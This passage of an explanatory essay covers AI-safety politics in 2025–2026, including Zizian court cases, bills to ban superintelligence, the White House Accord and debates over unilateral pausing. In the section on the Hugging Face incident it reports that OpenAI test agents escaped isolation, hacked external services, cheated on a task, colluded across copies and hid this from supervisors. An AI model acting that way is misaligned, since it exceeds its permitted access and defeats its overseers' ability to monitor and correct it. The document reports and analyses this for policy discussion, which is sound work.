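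Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty either. A judge first halted Dao's case in April 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025).

The case against Michelle Zajko is circumstantial. The district attorney said he had no "smoking gun", according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* (2026). His evidence includes shell casings from her garden in Vermont that match those at her parents' house, as well as text messages. He believes she had accomplices but doesn't know who they were. She has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself.

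The U.S. Department of Justice is seeking the death penalty for Youngblut, whom it accuses of opening fire during a traffic stop. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that the judge complained in September 2026 that the two sides were sharing evidence too slowly. They hadn't yet agreed on a timetable for pretrial motions, and she ordered another hearing for 23 November.

Nobody has charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive, and in November she won permission to represent herself (Fenton (2026), *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a hostile account by Ngo on a right-wing site, reports that the separate Maryland case against her stopped in August. Ngo also reports, in *Judge denies trans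 death cult leader’s release*, that a judge refused on 24 November to release her before trial, calling her dangerous and likely to flee.

The outsiders whose deaths have been linked to the Zizians were a landlord, a couple estranged from their daughter and an officer who had stopped a car. None of them had anything to do with AI, although some news reports call the Zizians an anti-AI group. If the prosecutors are right, the killings were not attempts to prevent superintelligence, and certainly not attempts to carry out the wishes of MIRI, which LaSota's friends regarded as an enemy. The violence of a few people is also poor evidence about the many thousands of other readers.

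But LaSota's blog, which the *New York Times* quoted in 2025, describes her fear that hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This fear is close to Roko's basilisk, and she met such ideas among rationalists. Anna Salamon, who helped to found CFAR, told the paper that believing AI will bring either utopia or death for everyone is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". The belief may be true, but a movement that teaches it to anxious young people has to teach them just as firmly that it does not justify hurting anyone. Yudkowsky tried to do this in "Death with Dignity", seven months before the attack on Lind.

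## 2026: proposals to ban superintelligence reach legislatures

Despite these scandals, people outside the community took up its central demand. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. Bourgon had asked senators for a very similar ban in 2023, but without the condition of public support.

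The signatories attracted more attention than the wording. They included Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, highlights three from American politics: Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the one-sentence warning of 2023, did not sign this statement. It did not specify who would enforce the ban or how, so signing it did not mean endorsing MIRI's treaty.

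A few legislators were interested in superintelligence before any AI had hacked a company. Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that his party's government had still not introduced its promised AI law. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice within a month that winter. In the second debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI for its support.

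In March, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill cited both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement. In April, after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model, a House subcommittee held a discussion with AI executives and academics. According to WTOP News' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". But in June Miotti was still complaining, in the magazine Persuasion, that most policymakers didn't take the danger seriously.

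### From Hugging Face to Amodei's essay

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to a task OpenAI had set them. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes some of their tens of thousands of messages, including "We should obey collective", and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI later admitted that the agents had also got into four other services. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds three cases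 in which Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems, and one involving Meta.

The agents were cheating on a test, which is far less serious than trying to seize power. But without being told to, many copies worked together and hid what they were doing from the people in charge. Those two behaviors would make a more capable AI hard to stop.

On 28 July, within about a week of the disclosure, employees of the AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government for a slowdown. The journalists Sanger and Volz called it a deliberate echo of Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt. The parallel is slightly awkward for a letter seeking a slowdown, because Einstein's letter, which Szilard drafted, helped start the American bomb project.

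On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and announced his departure on social media. According to Miotti, he said the developers themselves thought superintelligence might kill everyone before the end of the decade. He accused both companies of professing deep concern while racing ahead. Congress reacted to him much faster than it had to the letter. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a flurry of proposals the next day, including a Republican's call for a special session on AI and a Democrat's call for urgent talks with China. One policy adviser said most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Senators had invited Hinton's colleagues and MIRI's chief executive to speak in 2023, but Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss as advertising because he had just left the company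 he was accusing.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. Sanger and Volz thought it repeated his earlier concerns with more urgency. Musk replied "Dario is right", and Altman also supported Amodei, but Trump did not. Two days before the essay, a reporter had asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He said no, and that his only concern was not winning.

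Miotti argued that pacing would do nothing to prevent extinction, since slower progress still ends in superintelligence. His conclusion follows only if nobody makes good use of the extra time.

### The bills

By the time Amodei published his essay, one bill to ban superintelligence was before the British Parliament and two American legislators had announced another. Sobel introduced the British bill on the day Coxon resigned. ControlAI had drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and published the full text as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

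Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released the text on 23 September. Two months earlier, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Their bill would regulate powerful AI without banning any. The table compares these bills with the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September.

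| | Sobel | Sanders and Casar | Lieu and Moran | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans superintelligence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Other main rules | Bans most AI research done by AI; restricts dangerous skills | Pauses advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules | Companies must be able to shut down their largest models | Companies check their own models and hire outside auditors |
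| Heaviest penalty | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | $20 million a day | None |
| Position in December 2026 | Not law; the government won't support it | Not law | Not law | Signed, but not legally enforceable |

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill also covers "precursor skills", so that it can apply before an AI has shown that it meets this definition. These skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. If a developer's work materially improved one of them, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence, though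 prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer had ignored the risk or acted unreasonably. Letting AI do AI research without human approval at each important stage would be a crime in itself.

So the ban would begin well below superintelligence. Google DeepMind is based in London, and it's hard to see how it could keep training much better general models there. ControlAI may think that outcome is right, but it fits badly with Miotti's assurance that the ban isn't about AI in general.

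Sanders and Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, covered any AI able to "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which arguably described products already on sale. By 23 September, the definition required an AI to exceed people across most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

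The bill would also prohibit what it calls precursor characteristics, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as an AI system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify its own functions. Existing chatbots can deceive people, so a literal reading would ban a great deal. Casar said, however, that the bill would not pause all AI. MIRI's treaty avoids some of this problem by capping training computation instead.

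Lieu and Moran's bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, so it doesn't need a definition of superintelligence. The companies would have 15 days to report an incident such as a model resisting shutdown or hiding its actions, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to switch the model off. This power resembles the off switch that MIRI wanted, but it would stop one company at a time. Lieu pointed out that in June the government had used an export-control order to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because it had nothing better suited to an AI emergency.

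But the bill excludes incidents that happen during "structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the internet, but changing the bill's wording would be simpler. A start-up that built superintelligence before selling anything would also escape the rules, unless the department rewrote the threshold.

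Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government won't support Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures on national security. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. Even if this one did, Google could move the banned work to California, so Sobel and ControlAI present the bill as a first step towards an international ban.

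### The White House Accord

The executives who signed the Accord came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out the four layers of checks they promised:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works.
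3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses it.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

These are sensible precautions, and working versions of the first two might have caught OpenAI's agents in less than two weeks. But a company could carry out all four and still build superintelligence, because the Accord sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. It also can't be enforced in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The Accord does allow that governments might eventually turn the checks into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards.

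On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The government's term for all AI is now almost the same as the term for what Sanders and Casar want to ban. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

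### What MIRI did

MIRI played a smaller part in these events than its history might suggest. Its clearest contribution was talking to politicians. Soares told the magazine Intelligencer, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but that about six members of Congress later came through a meeting he had arranged with one, asking basic questions such as "How much time do we have?" This is his own account, and it doesn't cover what any of them did afterwards.

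Casar is the best example of a legislator whom MIRI may have persuaded. Mowshowitz says *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Casar that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that this prepared him to act after Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says his bill covers AI that can "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", and MIRI's treaty defines superintelligence in almost the same way. The drafters may have borrowed the phrase from MIRI, but by 2026 many other people were talking about AI in similar terms.

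A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. It heard from the heads of METR and Apollo Research, a legal expert, a cybersecurity expert and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. No one from MIRI testified. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a chance of about 50% that AI companies will automate all AI research by the end of 2028. He warned that they would then have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. Two weeks before the hearing, Sanders had held a private briefing for senators. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), published beforehand, listed the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

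There is no public sign that MIRI drafted any of the three bills. ControlAI wrote Sobel's, and Miotti says it has shared its own draft with congressional offices in both parties. ControlAI also organises politicians. Three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 British parliamentarians called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt its bill.

The Future of Life Institute made different demands in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), asking every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted something more measured than their ban.

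### Whether incidents or advocates moved politicians

Coxon's resignation can't have prompted either proposed ban, because Sanders and Casar announced theirs five days before he resigned, and ControlAI published Sobel's the day before. OpenAI's disclosure didn't prompt the Kill Switch Act either. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, just after the disclosure, but its text is dated 13 July.

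The incidents made more people willing to listen. Sanders's office gave them as the reason for his bill. Lieu said in August that the hacks made passing his own bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In a letter to congressional leaders, described in Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*, ten House members from both parties treated the Hugging Face attack as a turning point. MIRI had been making much the same argument in Washington since 2023, with far less response.

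Advocates seem to have had their greatest influence on what politicians proposed once they were alarmed. A thousand agents stealing the answers to a test don't obviously justify a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and most of the legislators who reacted wanted testing, investigations or kill switches. The sponsors of the two bans had encountered arguments for going further. Sobel belonged to a coalition of parliamentarians that ControlAI had assembled, and Casar had apparently read the book. It is quite likely that nobody would have written these bills in this form without the advocates, and that the bills would have attracted little notice if the incidents hadn't happened.

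### Voters and votes

The pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, found in September that 64% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". People who think extinction improbable could still give that answer, since they only had to think it likely that AI could pose such a threat. In the same research, 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

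In an October 2025 Future of Life Institute poll with a more direct question about a ban, 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or be developed only once it was provably safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that policy, so an independent poll would be better evidence. People also dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times cites, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment.

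Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he guessed that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing. This is hard to reconcile with AI's 22nd place, though the issue may have kept growing after September. He also cited a finding that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

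The pending American bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders has already urged the new majority to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most laws require in practice. Overriding a Trump veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need as many as 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

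Wiblin thought that some measures might get that many votes, including whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches. He expected a strong AI law to find it very hard to do so unless public concern grew further. In November, the LessWrong user ethanelasky (2026) reviewed the pending bills in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* and found only the Sanders and Casar ban much more ambitious than the rest. He wanted supporters to have something ambitious ready in case a worse incident suddenly made it possible to pass, and gave the Patriot Act as a model. Congress passed that law within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and many members who voted for it had not had time to read it.

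## Autumn 2026: the dispute over stopping without waiting for rivals

By autumn 2026 no country had banned superintelligence, and people at AI companies had to decide what to do in the meantime. Some rationalists thought that anyone who believes AI could kill everyone should stop building it at once, whatever rivals do. Others wanted the more safety-minded companies to stay ahead until everybody could stop together. Nearly all would have preferred a worldwide pause, so they mostly disagreed about what to do if one never came.

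Supporters of a pause had denied for years that they wanted anyone to stop alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Scott Alexander wrote a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a deal with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause by itself. In March 2026 the protest group StopTheRace.ai asked companies only to promise to stop if all the others did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Demis Hassabis had already informally agreed to something like this, and Anthropic had expressed interest without committing. Alexander called the group's request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

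### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors released on 9 July 2026. It takes the form of a story, because they think most AI policies fall apart once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, the announcement, stress that Plan A is what they think should happen, not what they think will. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the main steps:

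1. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both count their chips, admit each other's inspectors and stop all new training, but people go on using existing models.
2. In 2030 research restarts, with almost all of it public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.
3. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field. Regulators then stop it from becoming more capable while researchers work on alignment.
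4. In 2040 a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that China might agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but isn't listed as an author, says the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips. To discourage cheating, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first.

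Alexander gives three reasons for not stopping indefinitely. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as New START did. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could probably build a dangerous AI with them in a little over a decade. And once ordinary university computers can train such an AI, neither side can check that the other is complying.

MIRI's draft treaty deals with the last problem by banning much of the research, whereas Plan A would publish it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected on LessWrong that open research would probably lead somebody to a far more efficient way of training AI. He wanted the research kept as secret as nuclear weapons work. Another commenter pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew such a method, either could use it without the other noticing. To limit this risk, Plan A would rely on bigger data centres for most progress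 and hold back better algorithms, because an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be shut down once people know it.

The scenario also describes what might happen without such a deal. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how likely people would be to avoid an AI takeover under each plan. Five of the authors separately estimated how likely each plan was to happen. Hamamoto reports these figures:

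| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified worldwide slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: America sabotages China's projects and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: America slows its own companies by law | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

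Lifland had little confidence in the exact numbers and gave none for Plan S, an indefinite halt like MIRI's, though one of the authors told LessWrong readers that it "might even be better than Plan A". They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade, before enough alignment research is done.

Semafor's *View* compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside greed and politics. Its authors are hardly more optimistic about its chances. In August they suggested that America might start with rules for its own companies and seek an international deal afterwards. They thought this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer ideas to steal.

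### Alexander's objection to stopping alone

Alexander supports Plan A, but in "Against SURA" he attacked "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy he thought had become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which covers companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously. Under SURA, such a company must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Its employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. Such a country should ban or heavily restrict AI even if China won't.

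Alexander sorted everyone's strategies into two classes. Plan A was any strategy that aims at a global pause, including the indefinite halt, and Plan C was everything else. His Plan C is broader than the one in the table.

Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin summarises how Alexander's Plan C would work in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The safety-minded companies race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerous, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before a less careful company catches up.

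If those companies stop now, they won't have a lead to use later. The less careful companies will be in front, and the people who would have done the safety work at the crucial moment will have left. Alexander thought a global pause was the best outcome but unlikely, so a large share of the futures in which people survive would not include one. He also argued that SURA would make a pause less likely. Shane Legg had raised a similar objection with Yudkowsky in 2008.

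According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thought SURA made sense only for someone who accepted some combination of four claims: alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause, racing is wrong whatever its results, racing uses up precious time, and resignations help bring about a pause.

### When a unilateral stop would help

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. Let p be the chance of a global pause, a the chance that humanity survives with one, and c the chance that it survives without one. Then

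chance of survival = p × a + (1 − p) × c

A unilateral stop might raise p by showing politicians that the danger is real, and lower c by handing the lead to careless companies. All the numbers below are invented:

| | Pause happens (p) | Survival with pause (a) | Survival without (c) | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops alone | 10% | 70% | 40% | 43% |
| A company stops and persuades few people | 15% | 70% | 35% | 40% |
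| A company stops and persuades many | 30% | 70% | 35% | 45.5% |
| Pessimist's view: nobody stops alone | 10% | 70% | 2% | 8.8% |
| Pessimist's view: a company stops | 15% | 70% | 0% | 10.5% |

In the first row, 36 of the 43 percentage points come from futures without a pause. This is Alexander's main point in numbers, and Mowshowitz agreed that it was his strongest. If stopping lowers c from 40% to 35%, it pays off only when p rises above

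(0.43 − 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.35) ≈ 0.23

To be worthwhile, the company's decision to stop would have to more than double the chance of a pause. But for the pessimist, a rise from 10% to 15% is enough, even if stopping eliminates any chance of surviving without a pause, because the pessimist already thinks that chance is very small.

People who agree on the strategy can still disagree about c. *AI 2040* itself gives estimates of the takeover risk under its narrower Plan C that range from about 20% (Ryan Greenblatt) to about 70% (Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen). It is also unclear whether stopping would raise or lower p and c. If Alexander is right that SURA makes a pause less likely, both fall and stopping is a mistake. If rivals depend on copying the leader, a stop slows them down as well, and c might rise.

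### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz thought c might rise for other reasons too. He accepted that SURA would damage the fallback if everyone followed it to the letter. He expected reasonable versions to help on balance, but admitted that the direction was unclear. He argued that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but that not every person or group has to, since some can campaign for a stop while others prepare in case it fails.

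He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that", he wrote, adding that a person needs a very good reason to carry on. He isn't a deontologist (someone who judges acts by moral rules and not only by their results), but he thought racing to superintelligence broke about as clear a rule as there is. Most people would agree if a single laboratory were doing it for profit, but they might hesitate if they were sure a worse laboratory would do it anyway, which is the case Alexander asks them to consider.

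Mowshowitz writes in one heading that quitting a major laboratory while raising the alarm "obviously works". Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September supports this, since it had a large effect on Congress. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said on the podcast Doom Debates that when her volunteers visited congressional offices about four days after Coxon's posts, staff were suddenly asking for details. Before the posts, the podcast's host, Liron Shapira, had heard staff at one office flatly refuse to consider a treaty. A couple of weeks later, after the posts, the staff he spoke to wanted to know how much money the American AI safety institute should get.

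"Obviously" is still too strong, because earlier departures didn't cause a comparable reaction in Washington. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists several, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023, Kokotajlo's from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic earlier in 2026. The writer wasn't sure why Coxon succeeded, but suggested that the Hugging Face attack or AI's success with a famous mathematical problem had prepared the public. Elmore compared the reaction to water that boils after a long period of heating. If she's right, the earlier resignations mattered too, but someone thinking of quitting can't know whether theirs will be the one people notice.

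### A pause with a way back

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggested a conditional pause, in which a company stops first and starts again if others don't follow. This goes further than the StopTheRace.ai promise, under which no company has to stop until all of them do, but it is much less risky for the company than SURA.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a short pause lowers c only from 40% to 38%. The pause is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to about 16%, whereas a permanent stop had to raise it to 23%. But a rival who wants to win can just wait for the company to restart, and a restart might also persuade politicians that the danger had never been so serious. A conditional pause therefore works best on rivals who would like to stop but are afraid to go first. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said in September that they favoured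 slowing down, so there may be several such rivals, though it may just have been an easy thing to say.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin found Plan C hard to tell apart from the race it is meant to guard against. He compared it to a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his own side to dominate. Alexander's version is far more thoughtful and regretful, but Buterin thought both amounted to the same policy: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should build it first.

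Buterin took his standard from Alexander, who has been one of his heroes since his teens. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander had called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin wanted people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Racing fails this test, since every company can tell itself that it's the responsible one. *AI 2040* guesses that the heads of the leading companies carry on for roughly this reason, each believing he is the lesser evil.

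This is a serious problem for Plan C. Until the final pause, a company that follows it acts just like a company that only wants to win, so rivals have no reason to trust it and will want to speed up. The company also has to recognise the right moment to pause and then give up enormous profits. But a company can't use Buterin's test to work out what will happen if it stops and four others don't. Alexander's own fish farm story has the same difficulty, because an owner who keeps his filter on when everyone else has switched theirs off pays $300 a month and the lake is still filthy.

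### Where MIRI stands

In its published work, MIRI calls for everybody to stop together. In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky allowed that his "indefinite and worldwide" ban might start in the United States, but said China would then need to see that America wasn't seeking an advantage. In their book, he and Soares ask leaders to promise to stop if other countries do too. None of this is SURA as Alexander defines it, because MIRI has a plan for countries that carry on, up to and including air strikes.

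MIRI's leaders have even less sympathy for Plan C. Their estimate of extinction risk puts c below 10%, and they expect a careful company's superintelligence to be as deadly as a careless one's, so they see almost no value in staying in front.

### Elmore's objection about consent

Elmore wants AI stopped as much as MIRI does, but she thinks Yudkowsky has never confronted his earlier plan. On Shapira's podcast, she said he had wanted a small team at MIRI to build a superintelligence and use it for a pivotal act, a drastic step that would stop anyone else from building one. She called this a coup. In her view, he later decided that alignment was harder than he had thought, but never asked whether he'd had any right to try.

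Shapira answered that Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, already accounted for consent, because the machine would act on what humanity as a whole would want if people were wiser. He also thought Yudkowsky would have involved more people as the project got closer to success, but Elmore saw no sign of that.

Her argument is stronger. A machine that predicts what people would agree to hasn't asked them, and under the 2004 proposal nobody could have refused to let it start. That doesn't mean Yudkowsky wanted power for himself, because he designed the proposal partly to stop programmers from imposing their own values. Since 2023 he has also asked governments to act, which at least lets voters object.

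Elmore's complaint applies more strongly to Plan C, in which a few executives would decide when to release a superintelligence on everyone else. The AI Futures Project warns that even if they aligned it, a tiny group or a single person might control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. She wants a pause, followed by a public decision about whether to build superintelligence at all.

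### Should people work at AI companies?

Alexander and his critics disagree most directly about whether employees of AI companies should stay. The case for staying is that somebody will build the most advanced models, and that people who understand the danger can do more about it from inside. They can study systems that outsiders never see, argue against a reckless release and report what is happening. The title of an essay by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, gives the company's version: "You can't do safety from second place". *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists the essay among the topics of another episode.

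Critics reply that this reasoning is convenient for a company that needs to hire. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin told Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics. He accused the company of lobbying against regulation and failing to tell governments honestly how dangerous the situation was, while its public statements attracted rationalists and effective altruists. He thought OpenAI had once used its non-profit structure to recruit talented people in the same way. Some of his accusations concern private conversations, which outsiders can't check. Amodei has since publicly called for a global slowdown, though a company can do that while still hiring people to build its next model.

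SURA's weakest part looks like its request that everyone leave, whatever their job. By MIRI's estimate, the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so one engineer who quits removes about 0.02% of the workforce. The company can hire a replacement, so most of the effect has to come from what the engineer says in public. Safety researchers are much scarcer. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimate that an all-out race would leave room for just 200 researcher-years of safety work, compared with a million under Plan A. In a race, one researcher's year would therefore be 0.5% of the total.

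By this rough comparison, someone who works on making models more capable has a good reason to quit and say why, and someone doing useful safety research has a better reason to stay. The two jobs are hard to tell apart, since alignment research can also make models more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

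## Autumn 2026: attacks on the community's influence in Washington

While rationalists argued about whether anyone should stop alone, Trump administration officials were accusing nearly everyone who feared AI of following one ideology, effective altruism. The idea went back at least to November 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was blaming AI's unpopularity on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "defective altruism" during a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions.

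The attacks became a campaign just after Amodei published his essay of 12 September. Chip stocks fell, and the following Monday Trump claimed that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that it pleased only China, according to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle 2026). The Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (Mother Jones 2026) quotes a post in which Trump called people who warn about AI "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that the public would soon find out who they worked for.

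The next week, a memo by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House began to circulate there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" (some of them work to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp) and listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement. Both deny belonging to it. Before Dario Amodei's dinner with Trump on 27 September, his opponents circulated a second brief, whose origin is unclear. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that it imitated the president's style of posting, including a "WRONG!"

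*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes a divided administration in which Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed for more oversight of AI while Sacks argued for less.

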